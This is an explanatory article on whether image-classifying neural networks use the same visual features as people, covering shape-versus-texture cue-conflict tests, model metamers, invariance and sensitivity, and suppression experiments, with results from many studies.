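# Testing whether neural networks learn human-like features by altering and reconstructing images

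## What would it mean for a network to use the same features as people?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat". Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been neural networks, and many now match or exceed human accuracy on ordinary photographs. But a network that is as accurate as a person may still reach the label in a different way. For example, most photographs of cats show both the characteristic outline and the characteristic fur, so either would be enough to identify the animal.

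Researchers in computer science and psychology compare the features that networks and people use. A feature is a property of an image, such as an outline or a surface pattern, that a network or a person can use to classify it. Researchers can alter an image and see whose answer changes. They can also search for a new image that produces the same internal response in the network as the original, and ask people what they see in it.

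### From pixels to class scores

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size in this research, has one number each for red, green and blue at every pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. These pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sums, for instance replacing every negative sum with zero. A layer's outputs for an image are called its activations. The last layer produces one score per class, and a final formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. When Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, ran a photograph of a cat through ResNet-50, a widely used network, the output was 71.1% tabby cat, 17.3% grey fox and 3.3% Siamese cat, with the rest spread over other classes.

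Training starts with random weights, runs labelled photographs through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct labels more probable. Most of the networks in the early studies were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Training rewards only correct labels, so if fur is enough to separate the cats from everything else, it doesn't push the weights towards outlines. Wieland Brendel of the University of Tübingen said in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that we tend to forget there are ways to solve a task other than the way people do.

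Three kinds of network recur in the experiments. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image, so its early activations describe local patterns such as edges, which later layers combine over larger areas. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another through an operation called attention. A vision-language model trains on images paired with text. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two types of vision-language model. Dual encoders, such as CLIP, convert the image and each candidate caption into numbers separately, then pick the caption that best fits the image. Autoregressive models feed the image and a question together into a language model, which writes the answer.

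### Encoded, used and shared features

The claim that a network "uses outlines as people do" has three parts. The first is that the network encodes the outline, meaning that someone could work out the outline from the network's activations. The second is that the network's answer depends on the outline, so that spoiling the outline would tend to change the answer. The extent of that dependence is the network's reliance on the feature. The third part is that people also depend on the outline when they name the same picture.

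To test whether a network encodes a feature, researchers freeze its weights, record its activations for many images, and train a small second classifier, called a decoder, to predict the feature from those activations alone. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, an early CNN. They used cue-conflict images, whose shape belongs to one class and texture to another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Using activations from the convolutional layers, the decoder identified the correct shape, out of 16, for 77.9% of images and the correct texture for 65.6%. Chance was 6.25%. AlexNet's own answers matched the shape for only 19.3% of such images and the texture for 32.1%. The decoder had some advantage because it was trained on cue-conflict images and AlexNet was not, but the gap is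 wide. The activations contained much information about shape that AlexNet's answers did not reflect.

Encoding also doesn't show that training taught the network anything about the feature. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) decoded features from networks that still had their random starting weights. Their images included large letters made of copies of a smaller letter. From one layer of an untrained AlexNet, the decoder recovered both the large and the small letter with more than 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. They also trained AlexNet on images in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. Afterwards colour, the easier feature, was almost perfectly decodable, while shape was harder to decode from some layers than before training, even though it was just as useful for the task.

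These are old networks, but the distinction between a feature being present and being used still appears in recent work. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute much of the earlier work on texture, but they also describe shape as present in the deeper layers of CNNs without being consistently used.

The claim about people matters to anyone trying to interpret a network, that is, to explain how it works by giving its internal parts human-readable names. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, took 4.7 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out, and simulated the same choices from the activations of VGG-16, another CNN. From each set of choices they derived about 70 dimensions that predicted them. Many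 of the network's dimensions looked easy to name, such as round, green or food-related. But the human dimensions mostly concerned what things are, while the network's had more to do with how things look, and a direct comparison showed that even the similar-looking ones only approximated their human counterparts. A label such as "cat outline" can fit the ten images that activate a dimension most strongly and be wrong for the rest. Mahner (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models and found that dimensions recurring in many of them were easier to interpret than those found in only one, and that models with more of the recurring dimensions better predicted human judgements of similarity.

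The question also matters in practice. Hermann and colleagues point out that people who use computer vision often assume it resembles their own, and so may badly misjudge how it will behave. An experiment by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, shows how wrong that assumption can be. They trained a network on images speckled with black and white pixels. Its accuracy fell to chance on images with a different random noise, which looks much the same to a person.

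Larger training sets have since fixed much of this weakness. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), the best models outperformed people, who saw each image only briefly, on most of the 17 sets of distorted or unusual images. But the models' behaviour has not become more human-like to the same degree as their accuracy has improved. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya, 2026) scored 45 models against human data on four visual grouping tasks, and several closed commercial models agreed with people much less than their benchmark accuracy would suggest. Models and people also tended to fail on different images in *LAION-C* (2025).

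### Sensitivity and invariance

A perturbation is any deliberate change to an image. In a photo of a cat, for example, an experimenter might blur the fur or scramble the outline. An algorithm can also compute an adversarial perturbation, which is a change too small for people to notice that still flips the network's answer. If the network's answer changes but people still say "cat", the network is sensitive to that perturbation and people are not.

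A reconstruction test holds the network's response fixed while changing the image. The experimenter records the activations that a cat photograph causes at some layer, then starts from random noise and adjusts its pixels step by step, with the network's weights frozen, until it causes nearly the same activations. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, call the result a model metamer. The network, up to that layer, is invariant to whatever differs between the photograph and the metamer. If people see no cat in the metamer, they do not share that invariance.

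*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes both kinds of mismatch in one notation. D(x) is the network's label for an image x, and o(x) is the label a person would give. x* is an altered version of an image x on which the two labels agree.

- The network is too sensitive if D(x*) ≠ D(x) although o(x*) = o(x).
- It is too invariant if D(x*) = D(x) although o(x*) ≠ o(x).

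A stricter form of invariance requires two images to produce the same activations at a layer, not just the same label. In a network without feedback, each layer depends only on earlier layers, so two images with identical activations at one complete stage also have identical activations at every later stage and receive the same label. Images that match at a later stage may still differ at an earlier one, so the set of images that the network fails to distinguish can grow from stage to stage but never shrink.

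That set can be very large. Jacobsen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. Its output consists of 1,000 class scores and a large remainder that plays no part in the classification. They joined the class scores of one photograph to the remainder of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. The classifier was about as accurate as VGG-19, a standard network of the time, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7%.

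Altering images can miss a difference between networks and people that reconstructing them reveals. Suppose an image has an outline of strength s and fur of strength t, a person's readiness to say "cat" equals s, and the network's cat score is s + t. Weakening the outline by one unit lowers both by one, so an experimenter who altered only outlines would report a perfect match. But if the outline weakens by one unit and the fur strengthens by one, the person's readiness drops while the network's score stays the same. A search for images that keep the network's score fixed can make this change and so expose the difference.

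Altering the fur would also have exposed the difference, and anyone would think to try that when there are only two features. But an image has 150,000 numbers, so nobody can try every change. A perturbation that doesn't change the network's answer reveals an invariance only to the change the experimenter chose, whereas reconstruction can reveal invariances without the experimenter having to guess which changes to try.

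The metamer test can also miss differences between the features used by networks and people. Feather and colleagues note that a layer that simply copied the image would pass, because every reconstruction from it would be recognisable. The layers after it could still base the network's answer entirely on fur.

In practice, the two kinds of result do not always go together. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally resistant to adversarial perturbations, and people recognised the metamers of one far better than those of the other. Making a network less sensitive to small perturbations can even make it ignore changes that matter to people. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarially perturbed images with their original labels, teaches it to give the same answer within a fixed distance of each training image, but some changes within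 that distance may alter what a person sees. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to such class-changing alterations than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) analyses the conflict formally and suggests that adding altered copies of images to the training data may reduce both problems.

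### The standard human experiment

Both families of test need human answers to compare with the network's, and many of the studies get them from versions of an experiment that Geirhos and colleagues described in 2018. A participant in a darkened room looks at a small square for 300 milliseconds. A picture appears for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise, called a mask. The participant has 1,500 milliseconds to click on one of 16 icons in a four-by-four grid. Five stand for animals (cat, dog, bird, bear and elephant), five for vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six for everyday objects (chair, knife, bottle, oven, clock and keyboard). (The main text of the texture study from the same group gives 300 milliseconds for the picture, but its appendix gives 200, and only 200 fits the stated trial length of 2,200.) Few people take part, but each completes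 many trials. In the cue-conflict experiment, ten participants saw 1,280 images each, which took 47 minutes.

The experiment shows each image only briefly to limit feedback in the brain. A standard classifier passes an image through its layers once, whereas the brain has many feedback connections through which later stages of vision act on earlier ones. People can recognise an object in an ordinary photograph in a single glance of under 200 milliseconds, and the mask then cuts feedback short as far as any such method can. The experiment therefore measures what people can do at a glance, which is less than they can do with time to look.

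The 16 categories exist because nobody could be expected to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which include over a hundred breeds of what people would just call a "dog". To get a comparable answer from a network, researchers use WordNet, a database of English words that records, for example, that a tabby cat is a kind of cat. The network's "tabby cat" output therefore counts towards "cat". The 16 categories cover 227 of the 1,000 labels, and the rest are not used.

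The method for combining the outputs has changed over the years. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) chose the category of the most probable mapped label. The 2018 version added the probabilities within each category, and by 2021 Geirhos and colleagues were averaging them. The choice of method can change the answer. If "dog" covers 100 labels with a total probability of 0.40, and "cat" covers five with a total of 0.30, adding gives "dog", but averaging gives 0.004 for dog and 0.06 for cat, so the answer is "cat". The argument for averaging is that the 16 categories appear equally often in the experiment, so a category should not gain from being finely divided in ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues decided against retraining the last layer to give 16 outputs directly, because retraining involves further choices that could bias the result.

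Later studies have also changed how people are tested. Burgert and colleagues suspected that the silhouette icons in the original grid encouraged people to choose by shape, so they replaced them with written class names and added a "not clear" button for pictures people could not make out. Vision-language models answer questions about images, so comparing them with people requires a different set-up. Kang and colleagues showed people pictures either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, with the question coming before the picture or only after it. Average human accuracy differed by 14 percentage points between the hardest and easiest conditions, and by 24 on one benchmark. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat people who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and six beat people who read the question first and had unlimited viewing time.

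## What do networks choose when shape and texture disagree?

Geirhos and colleagues introduced cue-conflict images. The best known shows a cat with elephant skin. People call it a cat, but ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

Cue-conflict images became the standard test of whether a network relies on shape or texture. The researchers had also tried silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture. Networks recognised far fewer of these than people did, but perhaps only because their training had included no such pictures. This is less of a concern with cue-conflict images because they look more like photographs.

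### Building a cue-conflict image

Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, an algorithm that Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge had published in 2016. It combines the content of one image with the style of another by comparing activations in a trained CNN. Let F_ik be the activation of filter i at position k. Together these numbers record which local patterns occur where, and the algorithm keeps them close to those of the cat photograph. For the elephant skin it uses a summary called a Gram matrix, with entries

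G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

An entry is large if filters i and j tend to respond in the same places. Because the formula adds up all positions, it doesn't record where those places are. If one filter's activations at four positions are (1, 0, 1, 0) and another's are (1, 0, 0, 1), the entry is 1, and reordering the positions in the same way for both filters leaves it at 1. The matrix can therefore capture the fact that dark creases lie next to grey patches without capturing the outline of the elephant. The algorithm adjusts the pixels of a new image to make this total small:

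Σ (F − F_cat)² + λ Σ (G − G_elephant)²

The number λ sets how much the style counts relative to the content.

The shapes came from 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of the 16 categories in the standard human experiment. The textures came from 48 pictures, three per category. For animals, these were typically close-ups of skin or fur. A bottle has no such surface, so the texture for "bottle" was a photograph of many bottles side by side. All four networks in the study classified every source picture correctly.

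The source images could be combined in 7,680 ways. The researchers made 1,280 of these combinations, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis excluded the 80 whose shape and texture categories were the same.

The score is called shape bias. If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

For example, the AlexNet that Hermann and colleagues decoded matched the shape in 19.3% of images and the texture in 32.1%, so its shape bias was 19.3 / (19.3 + 32.1), or 37.5%. The other 48.6% of its answers matched neither and did not count toward the shape bias.

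### The first results

The ten participants were told to click on the category they saw, and that there was no right or wrong answer. Their shape bias was 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. The AlexNet score differs from Hermann and colleagues' because they trained their own AlexNet. Another ten people, told to ignore the texture, answered almost exactly as the first group did. A third group, told to ignore the shape, still showed a substantial shape bias.

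Baker, Lu and colleagues used a simpler method in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). They filled each of 40 silhouettes with a texture from another object, leaving the background untextured. Out of all 1,000 ImageNet labels, VGG-19 ranked the shape's label first for five images, the texture's label first for four, and neither first for the other 31. On average, the correct shape label ranked 209th.

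The researchers also compared the probabilities of the two labels for each image. The texture label was more probable in 23 images and the shape label in 17. Shape was more probable for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only three of the 20 animals. So even among the early networks, the strength of the preference for texture depended on how the experimenters built the images and which objects they chose.

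### Training that raises shape bias

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the preference for texture came from ImageNet, where texture is often enough to find the right label. To test this, they created Stylized-ImageNet by using a faster style-transfer method to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The repainting mostly preserved the outlines, but texture no longer predicted the class.

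A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. Both networks had the same architecture, so architecture alone can't explain the preference for texture. BagNets are networks that use only small patches of an image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet's top five labels included the right one for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images but only 10% of stylised ones. Local texture therefore predicts the labels well in ImageNet but poorly in Stylized-ImageNet.

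Training a network only on stylised images, to make it rely on shape, lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs to 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both stylised and ordinary images, and then again on ordinary ImageNet, raised accuracy to 76.7%.

Hermann and colleagues looked for less artificial ways to get the same effect. Standard training shows the network random crops of each photograph, some covering as little as 8% of its area, and such crops often cut the outline apart. Using only central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Changing the appearance of the training images also helped, and the effects added up:

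| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Matches shape | Matches texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + stronger changes | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
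| + longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The training objective mattered less. Some networks learn without class labels, for instance by predicting how far a picture has been rotated. A ResNet-50 trained on this rotation task had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on ordinary labels. Training with SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar activations to differently altered copies of one image, resulted in 37.0%. But a network trained on ordinary labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain the gain. Replacing the convolutions in ResNet-50 with local attention changed the shape bias little (20.2%, compared with 23.2%).

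### Two networks with the same score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. Suppose one network matches the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, while another matches them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, since 8 / (8 + 2) equals 80 / (80 + 20), even though the first network recognises one of the cues in only 10% of images and the second does so in all of them.

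The early results include cases of this. VGG-19's first choices in the Baker experiment give a shape bias of 5 / 9, or 56%, which suggests a mild preference for shape, but the network failed on most of the images. The ratio can also rise when a network gets no better at using shape. In the rotation network, matches to shape barely changed compared with ordinary training (14.2% and 13.5%), while matches to texture fell from 48.2% to 29.8%, so the network had mainly become worse at texture. With the strongest training in the table above, by contrast, matches to shape more than tripled.

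### Objections to the images and the answers

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the original experiment. The first is that style transfer copies colours and some local shapes from the texture image along with its texture, so a boat rendered in the texture of chairs may contain recognisable pieces of chair. A network could then classify the image as a chair because of shape.

Their second objection is that the texture fills the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A CNN pools evidence from all positions, which gives texture an advantage. Other experiments fit this explanation. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' preference for texture was weaker, and Baker and colleagues found only a small preference with the same kind of image. But a filled silhouette also has a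 much sharper outline than a style-transfer image, so the background may not be the only reason for the weaker texture preference.

The third objection is that the silhouette icons on the answer screen may have nudged people towards shape. Results from the group who tried to ignore shape can't settle this, because they clicked on the same icons. Burgert and colleagues also argue that a conflict between shape and texture shows which cue is more conspicuous, which may not be the cue a network needs on ordinary photographs. They prefer to remove one kind of information at a time, and in that test CNNs did not depend mainly on texture.

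Kim and colleagues tested whether people can recognise both cues by asking 22 participants to name the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. Agreement between participants, measured with Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People's 96% shape bias may therefore partly reflect textures that they could not identify. Shapes can also be hard to make out, though, as in an image with the shape of a keyboard and the texture of an elephant.

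The networks' results also suggest that the two cues are not cleanly separated. When Kim and colleagues compared accuracy class by class, the classes whose shape the networks recognised in cue-conflict images tended to be those they recognised in edge drawings, but not those they recognised as silhouettes. Accuracy on the transferred textures was also related to accuracy on pure shapes, which suggests that the textures contained some shape information.

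Restricting the answers to 16 categories is also a problem. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", and "rabbit" is not on the list, the experiment records "cat". With all 1,000 labels available, ImageNet-trained CNNs matched the shape in an average of 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. The restriction barely changed ResNet-50's shape bias (shape matches as a share of all shape and texture matches), which was just under 20% with all the labels and 22% with the short list. It affected some other networks more. The shape bias of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with large perturbations was 90% with all the labels and 74% with the short list.

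### A test with one cue per image

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which has 20 classes. Ten have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and cheetah. Each class has 300 images, and each image shows only one cue.

A program made each shape image by finding the object in a photograph, blurring its interior and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. It made each texture image by cutting patches from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranging them. People then removed the failed images. In a survey, 66 people correctly named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80.

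The scoring uses all of the network's labels. If the correct label comes r_i-th in the network's ranking for image i, the sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r_i over the N images that show it:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i

First place earns 1, second place 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. Shape preference is then the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, but the separate values remain visible. The researchers applied both tests to 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Five of them show how far the tests can disagree:

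| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Stylised and ordinary ImageNet | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| The same, then ordinary ImageNet again | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Mixed and masked images | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Adversarial, large perturbations | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The standard network strongly prefers texture on cue-conflict images, but in this test it is about equally sensitive to shape and texture. Training on blends of two photographs, or on images with regions masked out, made the network much better at recognising shape and somewhat better at recognising texture, but slightly lowered its shape score on cue-conflict images. Adversarial training more than tripled that score but made the network worse at recognising pure shapes.

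The third row also concerns the network that Geirhos and colleagues made more accurate by training it further on ordinary ImageNet. This network lost nearly all of its extra shape bias by the old measure, but kept most of its extra sensitivity to shape by the new one.

The two tests also give different results on whether shape helps a network classify ordinary photographs. With cue-conflict images, networks that preferred texture were more accurate among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, but networks that preferred shape were more accurate among different architectures trained the same way. With REFINED-BIAS, networks that preferred shape were more accurate in both comparisons. Among the ResNet-50s, accuracy rose with sensitivity to either shape or texture.

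One weakness of REFINED-BIAS is that Kim and colleagues judged it partly by whether training meant to encourage networks to use shape raised the shape score, so the test is less likely to reveal when such training doesn't work. The result also depends on the choice of classes. When the researchers used classes with less distinctive shapes or textures, the expected increases were no longer statistically significant. Finally, because no image contains both cues, the test measures what a network can recognise from each cue alone, which may differ from what it chooses when the cues disagree.

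### Adding shading to the shape

White contours on black and filled silhouettes also leave out shading. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, tested whether that matters. They rendered 3D models of 100 objects in ten categories, such as bears and mugs, each from 12 directions with a plain white surface. They then multiplied the brightness of each rendering by each of 100 textures from other pictures, which gave 120,000 images of objects with the wrong surface but the right shading. A second set was identical but had no shading.

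The test covered five networks: three versions of ResNet-50, a ViT, and SWIN, a transformer that relates only nearby patches to one another. Without shading, the networks matched the shape in 35% of images on average and the texture in 27%, and their shape bias was 56%. With shading, they matched the shape in 46% and the texture in 19%, and their shape bias rose to 70%. SWIN was the only network that matched texture more often than shape, and it did so only without shading.

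Students asked to name the shape did much better, getting 87% right without shading and 92% with it. The comparison is not exact, because the students knew which cue to report and the networks were not told. But even if every texture match had been a shape match instead, the networks would have scored only about 62% without shading.

One of the ResNet-50s had trained on both stylised and ordinary ImageNet. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, that training raised shape bias on the original cue-conflict images by about 15 points. Here it added only two points without shading and three with shading. Much of the gain from Stylized-ImageNet may therefore be specific to images made by style transfer.

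Shading helped people most with unfamiliar views of objects, but it helped networks most with familiar ones. People scored 95% with or without shading on the familiar views, from the front or side. When objects faced away, an unfamiliar view, shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94%. Networks gained 12 points on the familiar views and 8 on the unfamiliar ones. Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. That is plausible, but people had little room to improve on the familiar views, which weakens the comparison.

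The researchers then retrained only the last layer of the ViT to name shapes. Its accuracy on the shaded images rose from 62% to over 95%. The earlier layers already encoded the shape, but the original last layer gave it too little weight. But the test images showed the same 100 objects as the training images, so the result may not carry over fully to new objects.

### How more recent models score

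Several kinds of model now reach or approach the human score on the original cue-conflict images. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested models that generate images from text. To classify an image with a diffusion model, they added random noise to it and had the model remove the noise 16 times, each time with a different description, such as "a bad photo of a cat". They took the description that gave the reconstruction closest to the original as the model's answer. Imagen had a shape bias of 99% and Stable Diffusion 93%. Parti, which generates images piece by piece without diffusion, scored 92%. The best conventional classifier they compared, a ViT with 22 billion parameters, scored 87%.

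Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise was responsible, because it covers fine texture before it covers outlines. Training an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with the same kind of noise raised its shape bias from 21% to 57%. Adding noise during the test as well raised it to 78%, but reduced the network's accuracy on distorted and unusual images from 57% to 43%. Noise can't be the whole explanation, since Parti doesn't use it. Imagen also worked with images of only 64 by 64 pixels, which contain little fine texture.

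The generative models also differed from the classifiers in size, architecture and training data. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) removed those differences by training one architecture both to predict an image's label and to estimate how probable the image is. A number α set the balance between the two goals, from 0 for labels only to 1 for images only. Shape bias was highest at intermediate values. So learning to model images can increase the use of shape, but training without labels doesn't give the most human-like result. Chang Ortega and colleagues also cite recent work by Wolff and colleagues in which blurring the input of an ordinary classifier reproduced part of the generative models' advantage.

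Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, started from the fact that newborns see poorly. They collected measurements of how sharpness, colour vision and sensitivity to contrast develop from birth to age 25, and degraded the training images to match, with less degradation as training went on. All tests used normal images. Networks trained on about 1.5 million photographs gave these results:

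| Version of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 34% | 63.0% |
| Developmental, tuned for accuracy | 70% | 65.0% |
| Developmental, balanced | 83% | about 4 points below standard |
| Developmental, tuned for shape | 90% | not as high as the other versions |

The version tuned for shape reached 94% with a smaller training set. Earlier work had concentrated on blur, but Lu and colleagues found that contrast mattered more. Developing contrast sensitivity alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for developing sharpness alone. Networks that received the same degradations in random order ended up with a lower shape bias. These scores don't show whether a network uses the whole outline or only local pieces of it.

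Vision-language models fall in between. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the cue-conflict images to models of the time, such as GPT-4V and LLaVA, and asked which of 16 options best described each one. Most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%. The language part seems to have contributed little to this. Of the eleven models that could be compared with their own image encoders, five had a higher shape bias than the encoder and six had a lower one. Only four of these differences were statistically significant, two in each direction.

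Wording also affects the shape-bias score. InternVL, a vision-language model, scored 49% when the prompt encouraged texture and 72% when it encouraged shape. Jaini and colleagues found that CLIP scored 80% with a single caption template and 57% when they combined 80 templates. The 80 templates also made CLIP much more accurate on unusual images, so a higher shape bias again did not indicate a better classifier.

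*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent vision-language models on seven kinds of conflict, none of them shape against texture in the original sense, and collected ten human answers per image. One kind combined the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B, which slightly preferred the fine detail. When written words contradicted the object in a picture, people chose the object 67.5% of the time and Gemma-4-12B 93.4%.

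Prompting for a particular cue worked very well for some conflicts and poorly for others. The four models with detailed results all chose the written word more than 98% of the time when prompted to, but none chose coarse structure more than 67.5% of the time when prompted for it. Decoders trained on the models' image activations recovered several of the cues that responded poorly to prompting only weakly. For those cues, the difficulty begins before the language model makes any choice, because little of the information reaches it in an easily decoded form.

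## What happens when one kind of information is removed?

A network that follows texture in cue-conflict images might still classify ordinary photographs accurately without it. Suppression tests check this by weakening one kind of information, such as texture, and measuring how much accuracy the network loses. A large loss suggests that the network relies on that information.

Burgert and colleagues tested people and networks in this way for shape, texture and colour. They originally wanted to compare networks trained on everyday photographs with ones trained on satellite images, according to *Rethinking how models "see"*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where most of the team works. The cue-conflict test works only for everyday photographs.

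### Six ways to alter an image

Two of the alterations disrupt shape. Patch shuffle cuts the image into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. Patch rotation leaves each square in place but turns it. Both keep the fur inside each square but break the contours at the borders. In a 3 by 3 grid, each square is about 75 pixels wide and may still contain a whole ear, so Burgert and colleagues treat this grid as removing global shape. A 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up the parts, so they treat it as removing local shape.

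Two others smooth away texture. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which also softens the outline. A bilateral filter gives little weight to neighbours of a very different colour, so it smooths the fur without mixing the cat into the background.

The last two affect colour. Greyscale conversion removes it, while channel shuffle swaps the red, green and blue values, so an orange cat may turn blue.

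To check the shape and texture alterations, the researchers applied them to 800 photographs and took four measurements. For texture, they measured how much brightness varies within small windows and how much of the image's energy lies in fine detail. For shape, they measured how similar the edges are to those of the original, and how closely the changes in brightness from pixel to pixel match. An unaltered image scores 1 on every measure. The averages for each pair were:

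| Alteration | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Patch shuffle, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Patch rotation, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) later found in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that greyscale conversion left all four measures above 0.99.

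These scores are only a rough guide. The texture measures cannot exceed 1, so they don't reflect any fine detail that the new borders between squares add. The shape measures compare the same positions in both images. Jiang and colleagues showed that these measures drop substantially if the whole photograph moves sideways by five pixels, even though this doesn't change any shapes. A score of 0.18 therefore doesn't mean that 18% of the shape information is left.

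### How much accuracy people and networks keep

The main experiment used 50 photographs from each of the 16 standard categories. Each of the 20 participants saw every photograph once, in one of five conditions: unaltered, without global shape, without local shape, without texture (bilateral filter) or in greyscale, so four people judged each version. The networks classified the same images and were counted as correct only if they gave the right category a total probability above 0.5.

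Each result is the share of a network's original accuracy that remained after the images were altered. For example, the standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the unaltered photographs correctly and kept 27.6% of that accuracy when local shape was removed, so it classified about 26% of the altered images correctly.

| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
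|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet, another CNN | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy without texture as without global shape, and far more without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that this may explain the cue-conflict results. Removing local shape also hurt people's accuracy most, but much less than it hurt the network's. CLIP came closest to people overall.

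Modern training more than doubled how much accuracy ResNet-50 kept when local shape was removed, so the weakness doesn't come from the architecture alone. But that training included images with erased rectangles or pasted-in pieces of other photographs, so part of the improvement may come from experience with broken-up images, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

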